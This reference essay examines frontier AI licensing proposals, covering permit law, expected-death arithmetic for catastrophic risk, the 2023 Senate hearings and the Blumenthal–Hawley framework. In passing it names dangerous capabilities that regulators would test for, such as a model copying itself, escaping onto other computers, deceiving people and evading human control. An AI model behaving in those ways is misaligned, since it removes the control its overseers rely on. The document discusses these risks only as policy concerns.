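# Frontier AI licensing proposals and the authorization of catastrophic risk

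## What it means for a state to license a catastrophic risk

Frontier AI licensing would require a company to get permission from a public authority before training or releasing the most capable general-purpose AI models. The idea entered American politics in 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, recommended it to a Senate subcommittee. Legislators have since proposed several versions, along with weaker laws that make companies publish their safety practices but let them proceed without permission. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defines frontier models as highly capable ones that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. In this debate, a catastrophic risk is a chance of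 mass death or very large damage.

People disagree about whether licensing would make AI safer, and also about how government permission affects the status of a risk that a private company has chosen and everyone else has to bear.

### What a license is

A license is individual permission from a public authority to do something the law prohibits by default. Biber and Ruhl (2016) define this kind of permission more exactly in *The Permit Power Revisited*, though they call it a "permit". On their account, an authorization is a permit, whatever its official name, if a statute delegates the power to grant it to an administrative body, that body has discretion, courts can review its decisions, and the authorization affirmatively allows an act that the statute would otherwise prohibit.

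A wide range of permits lies between outright exemption and outright prohibition. Under what Biber and Ruhl call a general permit, an agency announces in advance that a whole class of activity may proceed, and intervenes only if it finds cause. Under a specific permit, the applicant files evidence, the agency assesses it and negotiates terms, and the activity may not begin until the agency issues its order. Most AI licensing proposals would require specific permits, the more burdensome kind. Biber and Ruhl think the expense is worthwhile where the possible harm is large and case-by-case conditions can reduce it. They also point out that such fixed costs burden small firms most and favor incumbents.

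Drug law shows how much depends on whether a product can be sold without the regulator's explicit approval. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company shipped a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance. The product contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI regulation modeled mainly on aircraft certification, retells the episode because Congress responded the next year by requiring evidence of safety before sale. But under the 1938 act, a drug could go on sale if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. The law did not require the agency's explicit approval until 1962.

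Several other regulatory tools are related to licensing. Registration means filing information with the government and then proceeding. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, describe it as closer to a "check-the-box" activity, which lets officials track who is doing what. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or report its risks and safety practices. An audit is an examination by someone other than the developer, and it stops nothing unless a law attaches consequences to the findings. Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court makes the company that caused it pay.

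The terms "license" and "registration" are not used consistently in practice. Guha and colleagues note that the Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides through a cost-benefit evaluation that ends in approval or refusal, which is effectively licensing. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, defines licenses even more broadly, to include registrations and statutory exemptions. A bill's vocabulary is therefore a poor guide to what the bill does. A better test is what the company may lawfully do if the authority never answers. A license applicant has to wait, while a company under a registration or disclosure rule can proceed once it has filed its papers.

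The same test applies to pre-deployment review, in which evaluators examine a model before its release, with or without the power to block it. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to share models with federal evaluators. According to the Hoover Institution, the order expressly bars interpreting it as authority for mandatory licensing.

Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) argue in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* that punishment by courts after the fact is not enough. Some wrongs are too serious for compensation, and late intervention can itself do harm. When Italy's data protection authority acted against the companion app Replika in 2023, they write, users who had come to depend on it suffered distress, so the regulator risked hurting people whether it acted or not. They would put the burden of proof on the developer before the product is released.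 An earlier paper of theirs, *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), calls this a "presumption of unlawfulness" for high-risk models. Their examples mostly concern discrimination, inaccuracy and manipulation. The argument gets stronger as the harm gets larger, since no company could pay damages for a catastrophe and there might be few people left to claim them.

It is difficult to say what a developer would have to prove to get a license. A crash test imitates a known kind of accident, but Guha and colleagues observe that general-purpose models have no fixed use to imitate, that developers change them after release, and that researchers have no agreed way to quantify catastrophic risk. Anderljung and colleagues are more supportive of licensing, but would still reserve it for the most dangerous activities, and only where other approaches look inadequate.

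### One in a million, times eight billion

Suppose that releasing some model carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number who would die:

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000

Each person's risk is still only one in a million. Most people accept risks of that size without thinking about them, and a regulator who looked at one person at a time might see little to worry about.

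The expected toll of 8,000 deaths is a statistical average that no actual release would produce. If a product exposed each of 8 billion people to a separate one-in-a-million risk, it would kill close to 8,000 every time, and officials could count the deaths and order changes. A release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone at once would almost certainly kill nobody. Officials can learn very little about that shared risk from experience, because a run of a thousand releases without disaster would be likely whether the true chance per release were one in a million or one in ten thousand.

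The physicist Adrian Kent made the same calculation in an earlier dispute. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, two groups of scientists examined the speculation that it might create a particle that would consume the Earth. One group put the chance below 2 in 100 million over ten years and called this bound safe. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied the bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got an expected toll of up to 120 deaths. He thought it clear that no government would have authorized a collider certain to kill 120 people. On ordinary assumptions about risk aversion, he argued, a gamble with that expected toll is at least as bad as the certain loss. Kent accepted that the actual risk was zero if current theory was right, but he objected that the upper bound alone was not grounds for reassurance.

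The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd", but safety regulators do it. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* is a since-withdrawn instruction from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to inspectors of major chemical sites. Its preferred measure of societal risk, the risk of accidents that kill many people at once, is potential loss of life, which is the same expected value. But it also records that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, so the measure alone did not compel anyone to reduce them.

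Kent also applied his reasoning to British radiation policy, which told operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing risk until the most exposed people faced a risk below one in a million a year. If each person's risk is all that counts, the imaginary AI release is right at that limit. But Kent took the standard to be meant for events that would typically kill a handful of people, so the equivalent limit for killing everyone would have to be about one in a million billion a year. The two readings differ by a factor of a billion, and choosing between them is a policy decision that measurement can't settle.

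A more serious objection is that the calculation leaves out benefits. An AI model that speeds up medicine might be expected to save more than 8,000 lives. Kent partly grants the point for the collider, but replies that benefits could justify such a risk and never make it negligible. That seems right, and it matters for licensing because calling a risk worth taking, unlike calling it tiny, requires someone to weigh it against the benefits. Another problem with AI is that nobody knows the probability. The collider physicists could at least point to the Moon, which has survived billions of years of natural particle collisions. One in a million is only an illustration for AI, and the true figure for a given model might be far higher or zero.

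### Leaving a risk alone, permitting it, shielding it

A legislature has three basic options. The first is to leave the risk unregulated, so that only general law applies. *Certified Safe* describes the United States in 2024 as a country where any firm could train any model at any level of risk, subject to some liability for negligence.

A state can permit a catastrophic risk by setting conditions, either in statute or through an authority, and allowing anyone who meets them to proceed. Some risk always remains after the conditions are met. This residual risk is lawful, and it is easy to overlook because public argument tends to focus on what a law forbids. If a licensed model met every requirement and still had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the license would in effect have authorized 8,000 expected deaths, even if no one at the agency had calculated that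 number.

A state can also shield those who impose the risk by limiting or removing the legal consequences if the harm occurs. For example, it can cap damages or create a safe harbor, a rule that protects those who meet stated conditions from liability.

A license is usually not a defense in court, though people often treat it as one. A driver with a valid license who hits a pedestrian can still be liable for the injury. The Administrative Procedure Act likewise lists the grant of a license and the recognition of an immunity as separate kinds of relief. A statute can grant permission without a liability shield, or a shield without permission, and a legislature could even shield AI developers without setting any safety conditions. Combining the two makes a large difference to the people exposed to the risk. A company with only permission still has a reason to fear causing harm, at least up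 to the limit of what it could pay, and a shield removes some of that reason.

### Public decision or official stamp

A decision to bind or endanger people has democratic legitimacy when they, or representatives who answer to them, had a proper part in making it. Legitimacy does not depend on whether the decision is right. An elected legislature may accept a foolish risk by a fair procedure, and a company may have no right to impose a risk on others even if it has judged that risk perfectly. Ratification is official approval of a risk that others have already chosen, without an independent public decision about whether it is acceptable.

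One view is that licensing turns a private decision about risk into a public one. Without it, executives who answer to investors decide how much danger everyone lives with. A licensing law would give that decision to an official who answers to elected representatives, based on evidence the company must supply and a standard it did not write. Malgieri and Pasquale say that licensing would let citizens "democratically shape technology's scope and proper use". Some polling suggests that the public wants this. Anderljung and colleagues cite a 2022 poll in which 52 percent supported a regulator that approves certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey in which 70 percent did. Support for such a regulator does not establish how much risk it should approve.

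The rival view is that a license would only certify a risk the company has already decided to take. By the time it applies, the company has picked its goal and spent its money, and it understands the model better than the agency does. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns of a "dangerous dynamic" when legislators have to rely on the expertise of the industry they oversee. An agency with no standard of its own would end up checking that the paperwork is complete, and the public would take the license as a judgment that the risk is acceptable.

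In the collider case, as Kent understood it, the American government authorized the experiments based partly on a safety paper whose discussion of risk was badly flawed. Physicists and administrators had supplied the criteria. After Kent's criticism, the scientists withdrew their reassuring remarks about the bounds and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought a new authorization. Kent was a party to the dispute, and the scientists maintained that their theoretical arguments were sufficient without the bounds. They may well have been right. Still, by his account, nobody outside the field had decided what chance of destroying the Earth was tolerable.

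Government control does not by itself solve this problem. The first atomic bomb test was entirely a state project, yet the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly told an interviewer that he would have stopped it if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, that limit meant accepting up to about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who worked on the underlying physics, suggested to Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up.

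British nuclear policy offers a better precedent for the first view. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, wrote in 1986 that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. Publishing guidelines lets people debate the acceptable level of danger separately from any one company's application, though it does not guarantee that their responses will change the guidelines.

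American licensing would also involve delegation, in which the legislature forbids an activity and leaves an agency to decide when to allow it. The legal scholar Richard Epstein called this an "enormous power in the state", and the 2014 version of *The Permit Power Revisited* sets out to answer him. He worried that officials would have too much discretion, which is nearly the opposite of the worry that they would rubber-stamp applications. Both worries apply to AI. If Congress told an agency to keep unsafe models off the market and gave no further guidance, the agency would have to decide what "unsafe" means, and voters would have little say in whether its definition was arbitrary or timid.

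### Seven questions for any proposal

So which view is correct depends on the bill's details, not on its use of the word "license." Seven questions identify the details that matter.

1. Is there a default prohibition? If the company may go ahead while the authority says nothing, the law is some form of registration, disclosure or review.
2. Who decides? It could be the legislature, an independent agency, a minister or president, a private auditor, or the developer itself.
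3. By what standard of risk? "Reasonable", "as low as practicable" and a numerical limit can give different answers for the same model. Some laws have no standard and ask only that the company follow its own.
4. Can the answer be no? This is partly a matter of legal power and partly of deadlines, staff and political nerve.
5. What can the public see and contest? Guha and colleagues note that licensing procedures rarely let the public take part, with nuclear reactors as an exception. Malgieri and Pasquale would publish the developer's justification, or at least a summary of it.
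6. Does permission change liability? A law may leave injured people's claims untouched, or it may reduce them in return for compliance.
7. Who among those exposed is represented? Americans number roughly 340 million, so about 340 of the 8,000 expected deaths would fall in the United States and the rest among people with no vote there. Children and future generations have no vote anywhere.

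## The Senate hearings of 2023

Between May and September 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held three hearings on how to regulate AI. The subcommittee's chair was Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and its senior Republican was Josh Hawley of Missouri. At the first hearing, ChatGPT was about six months old and the two senators had no licensing bill yet, so the witnesses were largely free to propose what they wanted.

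### Altman's three-part plan

On May 16 the subcommittee heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticizing current AI. In his opening statement Altman said only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, shows that his proposal became much firmer under questioning.

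Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from a commission. He asked whether AI tools should need a license too, and Altman said OpenAI had been calling for this. Graham then proposed an agency that could issue and revoke licenses, which would give companies a reason to be careful. Altman agreed that an agency should have that power.

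Later John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that some part of the AI community might, on purpose or by accident, use the technology "to kill all of us". He wanted two or three specific reforms from each of them. Altman gave him three:

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. It could withdraw the license, and it would make developers comply with safety standards.
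2. The safety standards would center on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. A model would have to pass specific tests before release.
3. Independent experts, who worked for neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

This is a license in the full sense, because a company could not lawfully release a model that had not passed. Altman was vaguer in writing. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asks the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", and only a license would make a company wait for permission. He does not propose a new agency there, but he does include "incentives for full compliance", which are an odd addition to a rule that forbids release without permission.

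It is also unclear which models the plan would have covered. When Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked for a definition, Altman said the easiest option was a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which the law applies, though regulators would have to change it as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and offhand gave two examples: manipulating people's beliefs or behavior, and helping to create novel biological agents. But he told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that licensing was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people in all areas, and not for what models could do at the time. These answers are hard to reconcile, because a threshold based on persuasion might have covered GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Altman had already told Hawley that the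 ability of language models to persuade and manipulate was one of his greatest concerns.

Montgomery disagreed with most of this. IBM wanted what she called "precision regulation", which sets rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the underlying technology, with the strictest rules where the danger is greatest. She did not think Congress needed a new agency, because existing regulators already had authority in their own fields. When asked whether AI tools should need a license, she said some potentially should. Hirono objected that regulating by use is hard when people can ask the same tool for a joke or for help with election fraud. This objection is stronger for catastrophic risk, because a regulator who looks only at declared uses has no reason to examine a general-purpose model in advance, and people planning to build a weapon will not declare it.

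Marcus wanted something close to drug approval. Before wide release, a developer would have to present a safety case arguing, with evidence, that the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would review it. An agency would monitor the product after release and could recall it. Marcus was the only one of the three witnesses to make weighing benefits against harms part of the license.

Marcus based his threshold on the number of users. He worried about products that reach 100 million people without outside review, and thought that releases to a million or ten million could reveal problems while they were still small. This approach works for harms that grow with the number of users, such as misinformation or bad medical advice, but it works less well for a pandemic, which a single user might cause, or for a model that escapes before it has any users.

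The two senators in charge had doubts about agencies in general. Hawley said that industries usually capture the agencies that regulate them, and asked why Congress shouldn't simply let injured people sue. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, warned that companies would easily outmaneuver any new agency without money and scientific expertise.

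### Tests before release, and a missing criterion

By the second hearing, on July 25, Blumenthal had concluded that the country needed some kind of new regulatory body. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he lists "a licensing regime" for companies doing high-risk AI development among the rules he thought the parties were converging on. He welcomed the voluntary commitments seven AI companies had made at the White House four days earlier, but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

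The witnesses were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two senior AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* of the July hearing (2023), Amodei wanted new models to pass several safety tests, some run by outside parties and government security experts, before companies could release them to the public, though he did not ask for a license by name. In practice this would prohibit release by default, and Amodei approvingly called it "prior restraint". He said he was agnostic about whether a new or existing agency should run the tests.

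Amodei thought restraints were urgent because AI might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months studying this risk with biosecurity experts. They found that the models of the day could supply some of the steps missing from textbooks and search engines, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that there was a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing steps within two to three years, and he told the senators to aim to have restraints in place by 2025 or 2026.

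Amodei acknowledged that the tests were poor. He expected testers to wrongly pass a model as safe at least once, so he also wanted a way to recall models. He said that if nobody could measure the risk, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". That is correct, but an agency with perfect tests would still need a rule for how much risk was too much, and Amodei didn't offer one. He seems to have thought that measurement was the hard part, since he told Hawley he felt it would "all work out well" once regulators could measure the danger.

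The tests would also come at public release, whereas Altman had spoken of licensing both development and release. A model can do harm without being released if it escapes from its developer's computers or an intruder steals it.

Bengio asked for licenses for people and organizations, with standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm. Regulators would restrict systems that carried "unacceptable levels of risk". He also wanted a government agency, partly because no legislature could write every necessary rule in advance.

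Russell supported licensing, outside testing and a national agency, and took the most demanding position on what a developer should have to prove. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, calls licensing providers a prerequisite for effective regulation, along with registering their hardware, software and possibly large training runs. He thought this need not be onerous, noting that restaurants in the United States need about ten permits to open, yet about 50,000 new ones open every year.

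The comparison with restaurants covers only the paperwork. For the products themselves, Russell's model was the rule he saw behind the regulation of nuclear power, aviation and medicines. A provider must show that a product meets specified safety criteria before selling it. Of developers who can't do that, he said, "If that's not possible, so be it."

In the next paragraph, however, he concedes that nobody knows how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk. No one could specify an approved design either, as regulators do for standard nuclear plants. A licensing authority could therefore insist on proof of safety and refuse every advanced system, or test for something easier to assess and accept that a system might pass and still be catastrophic.

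Russell chose the second course for the time being. He proposed a list of forbidden behaviors, including self-replication and breaking into other computers, and wanted any system that showed them removed from the market. He said these requirements were necessary for safety but not sufficient. He hoped the threat of removal would push companies to understand their own systems. By his figures, about $10 billion a month was going into AGI startups, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, and no government agency could match that. The weakness of this remedy is that a system is removed only after it misbehaves. That is tolerable for defamation, but a self-replicating system may be on other people's machines before anyone recalls it, which is presumably why Russell also wanted a mandatory off switch.

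The third hearing took place on September 12, a few days after Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for AI legislation that included licensing. The witnesses were William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University (Miller 2023, *Transcript*). Smith supported licenses for advanced models and high-risk uses.

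### What nobody asked for in May and July

In the May and July hearings, witnesses and senators discussed agencies, licenses, tests, audits, recalls and lawsuits. None said what probability of catastrophe would be low enough to permit a release.

Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, came closest to asking for one. In May he said the fundamental question about OpenAI's approach was how it decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy. Altman answered that a model had to meet "a bar of safety", and that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 and deciding what the standards would be. The company had therefore set the bar for its own product. Coons was short of time and moved on to whether developers should train models on written principles.

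Under the plan Altman described to Kennedy, auditors would check that a model reached certain percentages on certain questions, but those percentages would measure only its performance on a test. Even if a model refused 99 percent of requests for help with a weapon, the chance of a catastrophe would still depend on how many people asked, how often they tried again, and whether the answers it did give were useful.

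The only figures for tolerable risk came from nuclear power. Russell recalled that regulators had once required reactor designers to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and had since tightened this to once in a million years and then once in 10 million. He cited these figures to show what real scientific understanding makes possible, and did not suggest one for AI. The nuclear figures would not carry over directly because a core accident is a regional disaster. A one-in-10-million annual chance of killing all 8 billion people would still amount to 800 expected deaths a year.

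Bengio estimated that good regulation and liability rules could cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of a hundred". He gave this as a reason to act, and it is a good one, but the remaining risk would depend on the initial risk. If the chance of a rogue AI that killed everyone were initially one in ten, a hundredfold cut would leave one in a thousand, or 8 million expected deaths. If it were initially one in 10,000, the same cut would leave one in a million.

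Someone at the hearings could have asked who should choose the limit on risk, even though one would not expect a legislature to settle a numerical limit in a first round of hearings. A number might also have given a false sense of precision, since nobody could measure the risk. The July testimony included several references to "unacceptable" risk, in Bengio's spoken remarks and Russell's written testimony, but no senator asked either of them to whom the risk would be unacceptable.

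No one asked whether the public should be able to refuse the risk altogether, either. The closest they came was in May, when Hawley raised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus had signed it, but said his real aim was to hold back wide deployment until developers had good safety cases. Altman preferred audits and safety standards to a pause of fixed length, and added that OpenAI saw nothing worrying enough to stop it from training its next model. (The rush transcript prints Altman's answer under Hawley's name.)

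Blumenthal then warned that the rest of the world would not wait. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, was blunter: "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race." In July Blumenthal again said he did not think a pause would happen. These predictions were reasonable, but in effect they settled the matter. The senators assumed that people had no choice, so they never discussed whether people would accept the risk if they had one.

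An agency that can reject applications is not a full substitute for deciding whether anyone should build machines that might escape human control. Graham's proposed agency could have shut down a careless company, and Russell was willing to see a product kept off the market indefinitely, but in both cases officials would judge one developer or one system against a standard. The broader question should be answered before any standard is set, and an agency created to license such machines would probably treat it as settled.

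Altman told Booker that the values AI systems follow should come from society as a whole, and he wrote in his testimony that everyone the technology affects should have "a significant say in how AI develops further". This is more than most executives offer, but it does not include a say in whether AI is developed. In the written testimony, he also described OpenAI's gradual release of its products as a way to bring people into the conversation, but this means the public joins in after the company has decided to release them.

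### When the applicant asks for the license

Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said in May that he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. Such an unusual request is some evidence that the executives took the danger seriously. Altman endorsed an agency that could put his company out of business. Marcus, who sat beside Altman and had little reason to flatter him, told the senators that Altman's fears were plainly sincere.

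A more cynical reading is that established companies ask for licenses because licenses keep competitors out. Marcus himself warned of rules so burdensome that only big players could follow them. Altman's proposals fit this reading only in part. He said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that startups, open-source projects and independent researchers should have lighter rules. A challenger that reached the frontier would still have needed a license. Bengio and Russell, who had no frontier company to protect, also wanted licensing.

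The companies' motives matter less than they might seem to, because OpenAI and Anthropic could offer to accept conditions on their own behalf but could not accept the remaining risk on behalf of everyone else. Similarly, a factory's application for a permit to discharge chemicals into a river shows that the owners want to operate and are willing to follow some rules, but not whether the people downstream agree. A senator who took the companies' request as a sign that the risk was tolerable would have been mistaking their willingness to accept conditions for the public's acceptance of the risk.

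The senators also relied on prospective license applicants for the content of the rules. Kennedy asked Altman to send him his safety standards, and then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer them. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. Ossoff pressed him on which capabilities should require a license. Congress had so little expertise that it would have been foolish not to ask, and Marcus and the July witnesses also advised the subcommittee. Still, if Congress had adopted Altman's plan as he described it, a company seeking a license would have helped choose the threshold, the tests and perhaps the officials.

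By May 2025 Altman had dropped his request for a licensing agency. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for the American lead in the technology. In 2023 he had listed slowing American industry and letting China get ahead among the dangers of a new agency, but had still wanted one. Amodei's public proposals also became less strict. In June 2025, arguing in the *New York Times* against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, he asked for a federal transparency standard, under which developers would publish how they test their models and reduce the risks. Because this standard would require only disclosure, a company could comply and still release a model that had failed its tests.

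## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the licensing schemes researchers designed

On September 7, 2023, after two of their three hearings, Blumenthal and Hawley published the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, a one-page outline of a law they wanted Congress to write. Licensing was the first of its five headings. The AGORA database of AI laws and proposals lists the framework as proposed but not enacted (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). The senators did not introduce a bill on approval before release until 2025.

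The framework is one short page and leaves nearly all the design work to others. Several groups of researchers took up that work, and their schemes show more clearly than the framework what a license would involve, partly because the researchers were open about the gaps they could not fill.

### One page, five headings

The licensing paragraph in the text that Senator Blumenthal's office released covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and companies that develop models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. A general-purpose model may be dangerous because of what it can do in anyone's hands, while facial recognition is dangerous mainly in certain uses, such as policing. The senators did not say whether both would need the same license, and they did not define "sophisticated" by a compute threshold, a list of capabilities or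 anything else.

The senators wrote that these companies "should be required to register" with an independent oversight body. This is weaker than the heading, since registration alone would not make a company wait for approval. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), a supportive commentary from an advocacy group, describes a system in which companies would have to apply for and receive a license. The senators probably intended this, since they also mention "companies seeking licenses". A bill would have had to state explicitly that nobody may release such a model without a license.

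To get a license, a developer would have to maintain four programs: risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (control over the data that goes into a model) and adverse incident reporting. The page's wording requires only that a company maintain a testing program, which it does by running tests. The company would still meet the condition if those tests showed that its model could help someone make a pathogen, just as a drug company could satisfy an equivalent rule by running trials that its drug failed.

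The oversight body could audit companies seeking licenses, though the framework does not mention auditing companies that already hold one. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and Congress would consider giving state attorneys general the same enforcement powers. It would also report on technical developments and on economic effects such as job losses. Strong conflict-of-interest rules would apply to its staff, to limit regulatory capture and the movement of officials between the agency and the companies.

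The other four headings cover a lot of ground:

- Companies would be liable for harms, through the oversight body and through private lawsuits.
- Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries.
- Developers would disclose essential information about training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and would give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate models. Providers would watermark AI-generated deepfakes or label them by some other technical means.
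- Consumers would learn when an AI system had made a decision against them and could ask for a human review. Strict limits would apply to generative AI involving children.

In their framework, the senators named privacy breaches, civil rights violations, deepfake pornography, child sexual abuse material and election interference. Some of these serious harms were already happening. The words "catastrophe", "extinction" and "biological weapon" do not appear in the document. Four months earlier, a senator on the same subcommittee had asked witnesses to assume that someone might use AI to kill everybody, but the licensing paragraph does not directly address that possibility.

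### What the senators left blank

The seven questions from the start of this reference get these answers:

| Question | The framework's answer |
|---|---|
| Is there a default prohibition? | Unclear. The heading is about licensing, but companies "register", and no sentence forbids an unlicensed release. |
| Who decides? | A new, independent oversight body. |
| By what standard of risk? | None. |
| Can the answer be no? | Probably, since a license implies it, but there are no grounds for refusing, suspending or revoking one. |
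| What can the public see and contest? | A public database of models and serious incidents. There is no hearing, comment period or right to challenge a license. |
| Does permission change liability? | No. Companies stay open to enforcement and lawsuits. |
| Who among those exposed is represented? | Americans, through Congress and perhaps their state attorneys general. Other countries appear only as places to keep the technology from. |

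The framework's paragraph on licensing does not contain the word "safety", so an official reviewing an application would not know what the applicant had to show. A one-page agenda need not include a numerical limit on risk. Congress often leaves such details to agencies, but it usually tells them what to look for. The 1938 drug law, for example, required evidence of safety.

Sympathetic readers noticed the gap. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, wrote that in order to license AI firms "we need to define the key elements of AI safety, responsibility, and harm". The Center for AI Policy asked for specific criteria for which models need a license, with thresholds that the oversight body would adjust as algorithms became more efficient. It also wanted a fast-track form for plainly harmless systems, such as software that forecasts demand. For other systems, it listed what the licensing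 body should examine, including the developer's safeguards, its information security, and the model's ability to write malware, design biological weapons, copy itself and deceive people. The list covers good topics but doesn't specify how much ability to design biological weapons is too much.

### A license to build and a license to release

Anderljung and colleagues published their white paper two months before the framework. It describes a range of ways to get companies to follow safety standards. In the mildest, companies certify themselves voluntarily. In the middle of the range, a supervisory authority enforces binding standards and penalizes companies that break them. Licensing is the strictest because it adds a check before anything has gone wrong.

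They describe two kinds of license. A deployment license would let a developer release a new frontier model widely. To get and keep it, the developer would have to show that it complied with a set of safety standards. They compare this to drug regulation. A development license would apply earlier, before or during training, and might require security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run.

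Their case for the earlier license is that a model can do harm before its release, even if no one steals it. Developers often try models out on hired testers and use them inside the company, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A company might also never release a model and instead use it to develop products that it sells. American law requires permission to build something less often than permission to sell it, but it does so in some fields. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins have to register, pass a security assessment and accept inspections.

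People who cite the paper in favor of licensing should also mention its warning that only the highest-risk activities warrant a license. Anderljung and colleagues thought that the models of mid-2023 did not yet appear to have capabilities dangerous enough to need one, and that licensing them could create excessive burdens. Yet the senators' only example of a general-purpose model that should need a license was GPT-4. Perhaps they meant it only as a familiar name for a class of future systems. Read literally, though, their framework would have required a license for a model that the best-known academic proposal for licensing would not have covered. The disagreement was about timing, and it mattered less as models improved.

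Unlike the senators, Anderljung and colleagues gave grounds for refusal. They sort models into four levels:

1. If a model is "incredibly unlikely" to pose severe risks, frontier regulation should add no restrictions.
2. If testers find no severe risk but remain notably uncertain, the developer should monitor the model carefully, perhaps for 12 months.
3. If a model has both safe and dangerous uses, the developer should add safeguards such as identity checks on customers. The example is an assistant that can help design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them.
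4. If the developer cannot reduce severe risks "with sufficiently high confidence", it should not deploy the model, and should consider deleting it. The example is an assistant that can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic like COVID and order its manufacture by itself.

This is an advance because it includes a class of model that nobody may release. But it uses the phrases "incredibly unlikely" and "sufficiently high confidence" where it would need a number or a public judgment. Anderljung and colleagues seem to have recognized this. They want evaluations to be legitimate, among other things, so that decisions involving difficult trade-offs come from a process "grounded in legitimate sources of governance", but they do not specify the process.

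A legislature could fill the gap with a broad principle or a precise rule. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting mostly with principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and adding specific rules as regulators learn. They reason that detailed rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at prescribing them. In licensing, the choice also affects who decides how much risk is acceptable. A principle would let officials refuse a model because of a danger nobody had foreseen, but it would also leave them to decide what counts as safe. The public could see and debate the line set by a precise rule, but a model might pass every listed test and still be dangerous.

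Another choice is whether to license the model or the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This approach would suit a company that never releases its most dangerous model. The drawback is that licensing a company does not approve or reject any particular model, so the regulator would still need a way to stop a dangerous one.

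### One imaginary model, from application to recall

The most detailed design is *Certified Safe*, which adapts the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) process for new aircraft to an imagined Federal AI Administration. Suppose a company brings this agency plans for a model called Heron, which will take 3 × 10^26 operations to train.

At first the company only talks to the agency informally and reports how much computation it plans to use. Heron meets the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it enters the certification process. A smaller model would normally not enter it, though the agency could bring one in if its design were unusual.

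The company then applies for permission to train Heron from a board of independent machine-learning experts and senior officials. Training is illegal until the board is satisfied. The board examines Heron's architecture, its training data, the safety measures and the security of the data centers. The company also has to predict how well Heron will score on standard tests at several points during training. It has reason to be honest, because if its predictions are too high, it pays for security it did not need, and if they are too low, the board may stop the training run.

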